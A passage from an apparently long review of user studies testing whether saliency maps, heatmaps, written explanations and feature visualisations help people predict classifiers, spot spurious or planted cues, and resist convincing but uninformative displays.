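Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 per cent correctness 40 per cent agreed, and at 55 per cent correctness 37 per cent did, although both groups' accuracy was close to chance. Participants rated the explanations on five statements, and these ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct (r = 0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were near zero.

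The weak correlations are partly to be expected, because if everyone in a group guesses, their scores differ only by luck, which no rating can predict. Pure guessing over 20 trials would give a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the two lowest groups had standard deviations of 13. Guessing is a weaker explanation at 85 per cent correctness, where some people did learn to predict the AI but most correlations were still weak. However, a correlation based on about 50 people has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the contrast between the groups needs confirming.

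Such exact control made the task rather artificial. Baer and colleagues used no trained model and no real attribution method, and tested one simple rule on one kind of data. Real maps can be wrong in ways other than being shifted slightly to one side. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

These results also may not apply to planted signals. The simulated AI was always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI also pointed to the true difference between the classes. If a model relies on a planted hospital tag, a correct map highlights something that should not matter, and viewers may dismiss it as a fault of the map. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the model and of the explanation separately, which would test whether they do.

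### Learning from real maps what a classifier will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test with real attribution methods. The study collected data from 1,150 crowdworkers and had about 240 usable participants for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Each group saw the five images studied in each round with maps from one of six methods or with no maps. The new images never had maps, so participants had to apply what they had learned.

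One task used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background. The researchers chose a set of images that the classifier got wrong half the time, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its output. By the last round, people shown Grad-CAM maps predicted the output correctly 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for people shown no maps. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky study had no such comparison group, so this result is much better evidence that maps can help people learn about a background cue. It does not show that people could tell this classifier from a sound one, because they never saw a sound one.

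In the second task, participants had to work out how a network told two plant families apart by their leaves. In the third, they had to predict how an ordinary network would label kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. The table gives each method's usefulness score, which is people's accuracy after learning with maps divided by accuracy after learning without them, combined over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no benefit.

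| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For wolves and huskies, people predicted the model significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no maps. For leaves, the gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

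Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed there because they show where to look but not what to look for, as with the block animals, whose colour and shape overlap. Across methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

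A smaller study found a modest benefit on a harder task. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and see whether the network had been right about them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but never a map of the photograph they were asked about.

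People with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and people without them 55.1 per cent (p = 0.045). The confidence interval for this difference runs from almost zero to about 11 points. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly, so anyone who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71 per cent. Participants did not know this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network's mistakes. They usually expected the network to be right, and across all groups they correctly predicted only 36.7 per cent of the cases in which it missed an animal.

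The maps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they thought the network relied on were ones a map could highlight, such as legs and outlines. Without maps, the figure was 54.6 per cent. People who saw maps mentioned the background and colour less often, which may be a disadvantage if the network relies on a general property of the picture.

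Maps helped even less when people had to compare two possible cues. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper on the concept scores called TCAV, describes a test in which the researchers knew approximately which of two concepts mattered more to a model. Fifty crowdworkers judged this from saliency maps and were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

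### Judging labels

People can also do well at a task without learning anything about the model. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), crowdworkers saw a photograph that a network had misclassified, together with its correct label, and guessed which of five labels the network had given it. Some also saw five maps of the photograph, made with three methods. The two experiments had 150 workers in total.

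The maps made people worse at predicting the model. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 73 per cent with maps and 81 per cent without. Most workers in that experiment took part in both conditions, so the second experiment used separate groups and showed both the same 200 photographs. Accuracy was then 63 per cent with maps and 73 per cent without.

Even without maps, people scored far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, probably because the four other options were picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels and people could often rule them out by common sense. The maps could add little to this, and they gave people five more pictures to interpret.

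The result is still a warning for anyone looking for spurious cues. Shen and Huang sorted the network's errors by probable cause, and one group was errors due to context, such as predicting a shower curtain in a bathroom without one. In the second experiment, people's accuracy on these errors fell from 59 per cent without maps to 41 per cent with them. This group had only 18 photographs, but the first experiment showed a similar fall.

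*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) asked people to accept or reject a network's label. The 320 participants without specialist training worked on either ImageNet photographs or pictures of dog breeds, and always saw the network's confidence score. Some also saw a map, while others saw the three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the picture. Extremal perturbation, one of the mapping methods, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible.

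| Mean accuracy | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| With Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| With extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| With three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did best, significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people shown nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. The participants knew everyday objects well enough to judge many of the ImageNet labels, but few could tell 120 dog breeds apart, so a photograph of a similar dog may have persuaded them that a wrong label was right.

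These averages come from a deliberately difficult selection of pictures. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were photographs altered slightly to fool the network. If participants saw the three kinds equally often, a participant who rejected every label would have scored 67 per cent, more than any group achieved on dog breeds.

Heatmaps seemed more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match their usual frequency. On ImageNet, the classifier alone, using a fixed confidence cut-off, was right about 81 per cent of the time. People with confidence scores reached about 85 per cent, and people who also had heatmaps reached up to 89 per cent. But one kind of heatmap came from a program that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier, so the benefit need not have come from learning how the classifier worked.

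### Saying which object a heatmap refers to

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (June 2026), Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues report a favourable result on a still simpler task. They studied models that relate pictures to text. A user enters a word, such as "dog", and a heatmap is meant to show where the picture matches it. But these maps often highlight a dog when the word is "sheep".

The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related words have overlapping embeddings. For two words A and B with embeddings of length 1, the embedding of B splits into a part that points in the direction of A and a remainder r that has nothing in common with A:

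b = cos(θ) a + r

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Many mapping methods are at least roughly linear in the embedding, so the map for B also splits into two parts:

V(b) = cos(θ) V(a) + V(r)

The map for "sheep" therefore contains a fainter copy of the map for "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues remove the shared part before computing the map, a step they call orthogonal semantic projection.

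To test this, they showed 200 people heatmaps from five methods, with and without the projection. Each photograph contained at least two different objects. Participants did not know which word had produced the heatmap, and had to say whether it referred to one of two named objects or neither. They were more accurate (F(1, 1950) = 149.8) and more confident with the projection. The study's statistics imply that the projection explained about 7 per cent of the variance in accuracy not due to other factors, and the choice of method about 15 per cent.

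Participants could answer this question without knowing anything about the model, because they only had to see which object was bright. A hand-drawn outline would have worked just as well. They did not have to predict what the model would do or say what it relied on. The test also suited the method. The projection removed overlap with a short list of words that contained the two objects in the picture and one absent object, and someone investigating an unfamiliar fault would not have such a list.

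A clearer map could conceal a fault. If a model's "sheep" output also responds to dogs, a correct map for "sheep" should show the dog. Bilgiç and colleagues checked correctness separately, by blurring or restoring pixels in order of importance and recording the model's response. The projection improved the results for three of the four methods and left the fourth almost unchanged. The maps became easier to read without becoming less correct by that measure, but the human study tested only their readability.

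### Why better-scoring methods may not help people more

Several studies have compared the correctness scores of real methods with people's performance and found little connection. Colin and colleagues scored correctness with a similar test, which deletes the most important pixels. Methods with higher scores were no more useful to people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. *Are explainable AI (XAI) evaluation strategies aligned?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2026) compared three saliency methods on ImageNet. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the best method depended on whether the methods were compared by participants' ratings, their performance on objective tasks or the computed scores.

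These findings are compatible with a real effect of correctness. In the experiment with curves, lowering correctness by 30 points reduced people's accuracy by about 15 points. If the same ratio held elsewhere, two methods that differed by 5 points in correctness would differ by about 2.5 points in people's accuracy. With a standard deviation of 18 points, a study would need roughly 800 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, whereas Colin and colleagues had about 30.

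A correlation across methods has only as many data points as there are methods, so adding participants would not fully solve the problem. To be statistically significant, the correlation must reach about 0.81 with six methods and 0.997 with three.

Maps from real methods also differ in appearance. Grad-CAM produces a few smooth patches, while integrated gradients produces scattered dots. In the wolf and husky task, Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps, measured by how well the image file compressed, were more useful. If a more correct method also produces more cluttered maps, the two effects can cancel out and leave no correlation between correctness and usefulness. Baer and colleagues avoided this by using one kind of heatmap and moving it.

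The task can also hide an effect of map accuracy. People may do well whatever the map shows if they can answer from common sense, as they often could in Shen and Huang's study. With the foxes, even a correct map may have left out the information people needed.

Finally, some map-quality scores do not measure whether a map is correct. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common scores correlated poorly with how well people judged labels, but all three are higher when the map overlaps a box that a person has drawn around the object. An accurate map of a model that relies on the background therefore scores poorly, as it does when maps are judged by visual coherence.

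## Whether real explanations beat displays that only look convincing

Comparing people who see maps with people who see none can show that the maps helped, but not why. Highlights of any kind might make viewers look more carefully or be more willing to believe the model. To test whether a map's content matters, researchers need a group that sees something that looks like an explanation but lacks the right content.

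### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison display | What a better score with the real map would show |
|---|---|
| No display | Showing this map helps, for whatever reason |
| Random heatmap | The position of the highlights helps, beyond highlighting as such |
| Explanation of another case | The match between explanation and case helps, beyond a realistic look |
| Map from a faulty model | People do better when a sound model produced the map |

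The experimenter builds an oracle display to point to the right answer, so people should normally do better with it than with a real map. The gap indicates how much a better map could help.

A random heatmap is the simplest placebo, but people may recognise it as fake. If real highlights follow the lines of a face and random ones fall on the wall behind it, a viewer can quickly dismiss the random map. An explanation taken from another case matches the style of the correct one because the same program produced both, but it can also look wrong, for example if a dog-shaped highlight falls on a photograph of a bus.

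When a study shows people the model's prediction along with a saliency map, it also needs a group that sees only the prediction. Without that group, the benefit of a good prediction can easily be mistaken for a benefit of the map.

### Guessing ages with real, faulty and random maps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran most of these comparisons in one experiment. They asked 1,058 crowdworkers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a reasonably accurate network's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map.

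The real maps were integrated gradients maps of that network. The faulty maps came from a second network, whose training photographs had a planted cue that made the brightness of the background depend on the person's age. These maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random maps were soft blobs near the border of the photograph and were not computed from any network. The prediction shown beside each map always came from the accurate network.

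| Group | Mean error in years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

The error was 10.0 years for people with no help and 8.0 years for people with real maps, but the prediction alone accounts for 1.6 years of that difference. If the researchers had tested only those two groups, they might have credited the maps with the full two-year improvement. By the same faulty comparison, even random maps would seem to improve guesses by 1.3 years.

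None of the differences between the four groups with predictions was statistically significant, but a useful effect is still possible. Judging by the confidence intervals, the advantage of real maps over random ones could be anything from about zero to 1.4 years. Chu and colleagues calculated a 93 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference, but they seem to have used the number of guesses as their sample size rather than the number of people, and each person made about ten guesses.

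The mean errors fall in the expected order, lowest with real maps and highest with random maps, but two other groups make that order look like chance. One group saw faulty maps and the other saw random maps, both without the usual statement of the network's accuracy. Their mean errors were 8.2 and 8.0 years respectively, so the second group did as well as the people with real maps.

The real maps may also have been weak examples of integrated gradients maps, because the researchers dropped the signs of the attributions, the part that depends most on the network. People who saw the real maps without the prediction had an error of 9.7 years, not significantly better than people with no help. People did better with a written guide, which Chu and colleagues based on going through 200 maps by hand. They told this group that the network relied mainly on the areas around the eyes and on lines in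 the face. The group did significantly better than people with no help, even without seeing a prediction.

Faulty maps did not significantly reduce people's trust in the network either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each guess was to the network's prediction. With faulty or random maps, guesses were about half a year further from the prediction than with no map, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. This is discouraging for the use of maps to warn people about a bad model, but the predictions in this experiment came from the accurate network, so it was sensible to ignore a strange map and follow the prediction. In a planted-signal test, ignoring the map would be a mistake because the map and the predictions come from the same flawed model.

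### Random highlights in fake hotel reviews

Random highlights did help people in a task with text. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor or fakes invented by paid writers. People do hardly better than chance at this, while a simple classifier that weights individual words was right 87 per cent of the time.

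Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The heatmap highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in each review, using darker blue for larger weights. It did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", so it did not reveal the classifier's answer. The heatmap alone improved people's accuracy only slightly. Showing the classifier's answer raised accuracy by about 21 per cent relative to no help, and adding a statement that the classifier was highly accurate brought the gain to about 46 per cent.

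In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the workers' decisions and estimated how much each type of explanation added to their accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the most important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

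All three gains are clearly above zero. A study without the random heatmap would have reported that highlighting the important words raised accuracy by ten percentage points. That is true but misleading, because highlighting random words raised it by about seven. The remaining three points may be a real benefit of highlighting the important words rather than random ones. If the groups varied about equally, the confidence interval for this three-point difference runs from roughly zero to six points.

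Random highlights are unlikely to have worked by marking important words by accident. In a review of 100 words, ten random words would include on average only one of the ten most important. A better explanation is that the highlights made people more willing to accept the classifier's answer. Suppose a worker agrees with the classifier on a proportion t of the reviews, with no idea when it is right. The worker's accuracy is then:

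accuracy = 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t

If any display raises agreement with the classifier by 13.5 percentage points, accuracy rises by ten points, although the worker has learned nothing about reviews or the classifier. The same extra agreement would not change accuracy if the classifier were right half the time, and would lower it if the classifier were right less often than that.

Lai and Tan found that people accepted the classifier's correct answers more often than its incorrect ones, which suggests they used some judgement. But adding a heatmap to the classifier's answer had about the same effect as stating that the classifier was accurate, as one would expect if the heatmap worked largely as a recommendation.

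### How much an explanation could be worth

A ten-point gain is hard to judge without knowing how large a gain was possible. Guo and colleagues measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always takes the best action. With information V, this person's average score is:

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here, s is the truth (the review is fake or genuine), a is the decision, and u(a, s) is the score for making that decision when the truth is s. The inner average is the expected score of one decision, given the information. The ideal decision-maker picks the decision with the highest expected score, and the outer average runs over all cases.

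R(∅) is the best score possible with no information about the case. If half the reviews are fake and each correct answer scores 1, R(∅) is 0.5. If an ideal reader of the text (X) would be right 90 per cent of the time, R(X) is 0.9. The difference of 0.4 is the most any explanation could add by helping people use the text better.

The same method can measure what an explanation Z conveys on its own, R(Z) − R(∅), and what it adds to people's unaided decisions A:

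R(A and Z) − R(A)

The second quantity matters more in practice, because an explanation may be full of information that people already have.

In the review task, the heatmap of important words and the similar reviews each conveyed 40 to 50 per cent of the possible gain on their own. They also contained roughly a quarter to two-fifths of what people's decisions without explanations had missed. Those decisions captured a gain of about 0.1, a fifth of what was possible, so the total possible gain was about 0.5. The heatmap's actual gain of 0.10 was about another fifth. These estimates are rough, since a total of 0.5 would make the ideal reader almost infallible, though the classifier was wrong about 13 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues also had to recreate the explanations because the published data did not include them. This affects the estimates of what the explanations conveyed, but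 not the gains in people's accuracy.

They contrast this with data from Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that wasn't already reflected in people's decisions, and accuracy changed by between −0.02 and +0.01. The researchers could have learned from a pilot study without explanations that there was little to gain.

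When the question is whether a review is fake, an ideal decision-maker who has the text gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from the text and the prediction. This argument does not apply when the question is whether a model is flawed. Two models can give the same prediction for an image but have different maps, so a map can contain information about the model that the image does not.

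Guo and colleagues also tried a task of this second kind, where the respondent had to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into distinct patterns. Three features conveyed nearly everything an ideal judge needed, yet they improved accuracy by only 0.02, and five features by 0.04. The respondent was a language model, so this is only weak evidence about people.

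### An oracle map that people could not read

A perfect display can also fail if viewers do not know how to read it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was sound, but the other had learned from mislabelled photographs in which every positive example showed a car, van or truck. Participants studied 32 examples and then answered questions such as which network was more likely to be right about a given photograph.

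The oracle map followed simple rules. If a network predicted a bus or train, the map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If the network predicted neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both networks made the same prediction, their maps highlighted the same object, but the more confident network's map was brighter. Anyone who knew the rules could always find the right answer by comparing the two maps.

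Some participants saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them while answering. People without maps were right 67.8 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy in choosing the better network | Maps with the examples only | Maps throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

No group differed significantly from the people without maps, not even the group given a perfect map (the oracle). The sample is far too small to show that saliency maps cannot help with this task. The 42 people whose answers counted were spread over seven groups, or about six per group. The oracle's advantage of 7.8 points has a confidence interval of about −5 to +21 points, and even that is too narrow, because the published intervals treat every answer as independent. Detecting an advantage of 7.8 points with 80 per cent power would take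 about 520 independent answers per group, and these groups had about 90 answers each.

Anyone who understood the oracle's rules could have answered every question about a photograph correctly, so the score of 75.6 per cent indicates that many participants did not understand them. Nobody had explained the rules, and participants interpreted the maps in very different ways. One person with oracle maps thought that a network looked for "long horizontal smears". The oracle therefore set an upper limit on the information in a map, but not on how easily people could use it. A display that named the better network would have contained no more information but would surely have produced nearly perfect scores.

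The result is thus weak evidence against real saliency maps, and it doesn't show that the task was impossible. People had trouble understanding the maps they saw. Similarly, in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, many people with fully correct heatmaps still scored near chance.

The written answers suggest that participants did learn something from the oracle maps. Five of the 12 people who saw them wrote that one network reacted to cars, compared with one of six without maps and three of 24 with real maps. An engineer who has to find a planted fault needs this kind of description, even if it does not help in choosing between networks for a single photograph.

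Maps can also distract people from a simple pattern. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer. When the network had reported no bus or train, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real maps and four of the 12 with oracle maps did. The difference between people with no maps and those with real maps is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002, exact test), although Im and colleagues picked out the pattern after reading participants' answers.

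The oracle was not an upper limit in this second task, because its maps did not determine the answer to every question. Accuracy was 68.1 per cent with oracle maps throughout and 56.9 per cent without maps, but the difference was again not significant.

### Feeling helped and being helped

People's opinions of a display depend even less on its content than their decisions do. In the age-guessing study, participants gave a single rating from 1 to 7 for how easy the explanations were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. Real maps averaged 5.37, faulty maps 5.05 and random maps 4.71. So most people gave a fairly good rating to blobs that did not touch the face, though some of them may have meant only that a blob is easy to understand.

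Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied explanations of wrong answers directly. Their 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and these always came with an explanation that supported them, so a convincing explanation could mislead people.

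Some participants saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Others saw words that earlier participants had highlighted to explain their own answers. One comparison group saw only the AI's answer marked in the passage, and another saw no highlights. Other groups read written explanations.

People found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but not significantly more helpful than a mark on the answer, which shows where the answer comes from but gives no reason for it. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people judged the answers. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest accuracy. With about 15 people per group and eight answers each, the study could have detected only large differences in accuracy,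 perhaps 17 points or more.

Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations judged the answers less accurately. Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that good explanations of wrong answers do harm. But judging accurately may also have lowered trust, because participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, and anyone who had noticed that several were wrong had good reason to trust the AI less. Pafla and colleagues also point out that distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time. If the AI had usually been right, trusting participants might have done better than suspicious ones.

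Baer and colleagues' participants were similarly poor judges of their own understanding.

### Swapped text and artificial respondents

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used explanations of other cases as a placebo. A model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and respondents judged whether the forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. Every respondent received the input data, a numerical attribution score for each input and statistics on the model's accuracy. Some also received a written explanation of the forecast, and others received the explanation of a different week's forecast.

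The respondents were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | No text | Real text | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.450 | 0.479 | 0.458 |
| Mean confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are not significant. Real text raised confidence (p = 0.002), while the effect of swapped text fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raises confidence. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a modest effect of content.

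The accuracy figures are a poor test of whether the text was useful. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a medium error, so a respondent who always answered "medium" would have scored 0.483, better than any group. In another experiment in the same paper, respondents with the same information and no text scored 0.417 instead of 0.450, a larger difference than the apparent benefit of real text. The text mostly restated in words the attribution scores that respondents already had, so the experiment cannot show what an explanation would add for someone without them.

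A further experiment by Lukassen and colleagues comes closer to testing a planted signal. They altered the input data so that, for instance, a winter week seemed to follow weeks of very low consumption. Respondents then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30 per cent of the altered cases as unreliable without text, but only 15 per cent with text that described the strange figures as if they made sense.

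Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But the text also reduced false alarms on normal cases from 5 to 1.7 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 with or without the text, while the criterion for flagging a case rises from about 1.1 to 1.6. The text therefore made respondents more reluctant to flag anything, but no worse at telling altered cases from normal ones. The extra misses are still serious if a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm.

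Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by Shymanski and colleagues in which users were as satisfied with explanations that contained no useful information as with ones they could act on.

### Why uninformative displays convince people

One proposed cause is what Pafla and colleagues call explanation confirmation bias, where people approve of an explanation if its highlights match what they already thought was relevant. A participant in the age-guessing study described doing something similar, using highlights near places that "might actually matter", such as the neck or eyes, and dismissing the rest.

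With a planted signal, a viewer with this habit would blame an accurate map and keep trusting the flawed model. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because these studies did not vary what participants expected. Researchers could test it by telling one group that the relevant feature is in the background and another that it is in the object, then showing both groups the same maps.

The tests with edge detectors and watermarks support the idea that highlights tend to fall on objects whatever the model has learned, which may also be why they look right. But this cannot be the whole reason people accept empty displays. Chu and colleagues placed their random blobs near the border of the photograph, away from the face, and people still rated them 4.71 out of 7. At most, the position of the highlights might explain why real and faulty maps scored a little higher than the blobs.

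Deference to the machine has the best experimental support, because researchers have varied what they told people about the machine. Lai and Tan gave some workers false statements of the classifier's accuracy. Workers accepted its answers more often with a statement than without one, even when the statement implied that the classifier was poor. Chu and colleagues found that showing people the network's prediction increased their error by 1.1 years when the human guess was good and the network's was poor.

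These experiments show that people defer to predictions and to statements about accuracy. The hotel-review results suggest that random heatmaps also increase deference, but in the age-guessing study, people with random maps moved no closer to the prediction than people with no map. Random words in a review may look more meaningful than a blob on a wall. People guessing ages can also adjust partway towards the prediction, whereas people judging reviews must accept or reject the classifier's answer. A study could separate deference from better judgement by reporting how often people accept correct and incorrect predictions with each display.

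## Whether feature visualisations help people predict what a unit responds to

People in the age-guessing and hotel-review studies could improve their scores by deferring to the model's prediction. Participants in tests of feature visualisations can't do this, because they have to predict the network's response without seeing it. A feature visualisation should help them if it shows what the chosen part of the network responds to.

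### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues developed a task that several later studies adapted. They tested feature maps of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that classifies everyday photographs. They took a map's average activation over the whole image as its response, and ranked 50,000 photographs by that response. Later studies call such a map a unit. A trial has four steps:

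1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They are either feature visualisations or exemplars, here taken from both ends of the ranking.
2. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of the ranking.
3. The participant picks the query image that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
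4. The screen shows the right answer.

The researchers get the right answer by running the two photographs through the network, so they can test any unit of an ordinary network without planting a signal. But there is no agreed description of what the unit responds to, so the task can show that people predict the unit's response correctly, but not that they have identified the feature.

In the first experiment, 10 people who were familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations and 92 per cent with exemplars. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars than with feature visualisations.

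A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images.

| | Feature visualisations | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong image only | 64% | 73% |

Exemplars also did better in the two arrangements between these extremes. Borowski and colleagues describe the second experiment as a replication, and it confirms that exemplars help more. But accuracy with feature visualisations was ten points lower than in the first experiment, with the same arrangement of images. Given the published standard errors, chance differences between participants are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The units or the changed procedure may explain it, so 82 per cent is probably a favourable estimate.

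The second experiment included 10 experts and 13 lay people, whose scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but lay people evidently can do the task. Scores were slightly, but not significantly, higher for units chosen as easy to interpret than for random ones.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the feature visualisations were. Their ratings averaged about zero on a scale from −100 to +100, and a few people found the visualisations exhausting to interpret.

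### Why exemplars changed the verdict

Borowski and colleagues found that feature visualisations raised accuracy by roughly 30 points compared with no images, while exemplars raised it by roughly 40. Finding exemplars only requires ranking a set of photographs, and the researchers, who had included them as a simple baseline, were surprised that they did better. Without that baseline, the visualisations would have looked like a clear success.

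The comparison may favour exemplars because they come from the same end of the ranking as the correct query image and may resemble it in ways that don't affect the unit. If the exemplars and the correct query image all show dogs on grass, a participant can match them without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur or the grass.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images, so natural images are the right test. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, but an engineer looking for a spurious cue needs to know whether the unit responds to, for example, an animal's fur or the grass around it.

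### Covering part of a photograph

The main advantage of synthesised images is supposed to be that they separate the cause of a unit's response from whatever appears alongside it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears from the image.

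They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. A program chose the positions that made the unit's activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and picked the copy that activated the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, participants can no longer choose by matching the overall scene to the reference images, and have to judge whether each square hides the part the unit responds to.

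The study compared five displays, with 50 crowdworkers for each:

- no reference images
- feature visualisations
- exemplars
- a mixture of exemplars and feature visualisations
- exemplars with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit

People were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images and 67 per cent of the time with feature visualisations (68 in the paper's abstract). With the other three kinds of reference image, they were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time. All four kinds helped significantly, but none helped significantly more than another.

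People scored above 50 per cent without reference images because they could guess some answers from the photograph alone. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent, as would someone who always chose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Feature visualisations removed only about a sixth of the errors that people made without them.

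Feature visualisations thus showed no advantage on the question where they were supposed to help most. The standard errors still allow an advantage over exemplars of perhaps five or six points. The task may also have left little room for any display to help. The blurred exemplars came close to showing the cause but helped no more than the other displays, and even two of the researchers who designed the experiment scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

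The squares may have been too coarse, or nine pictures may not be enough for people to work out what many of these units respond to. Whatever the reason, the equal scores are weaker evidence against feature visualisations than the gaps of 10 and 19 points in the first task.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used Inception V1, which is small and old. A larger network has more units, so each might represent one feature instead of several and be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks. The largest network had 89 million parameters, compared with Inception V1's 6.8 million. Two of the networks had learned from 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers took part, and about 30 people judged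 each unit.

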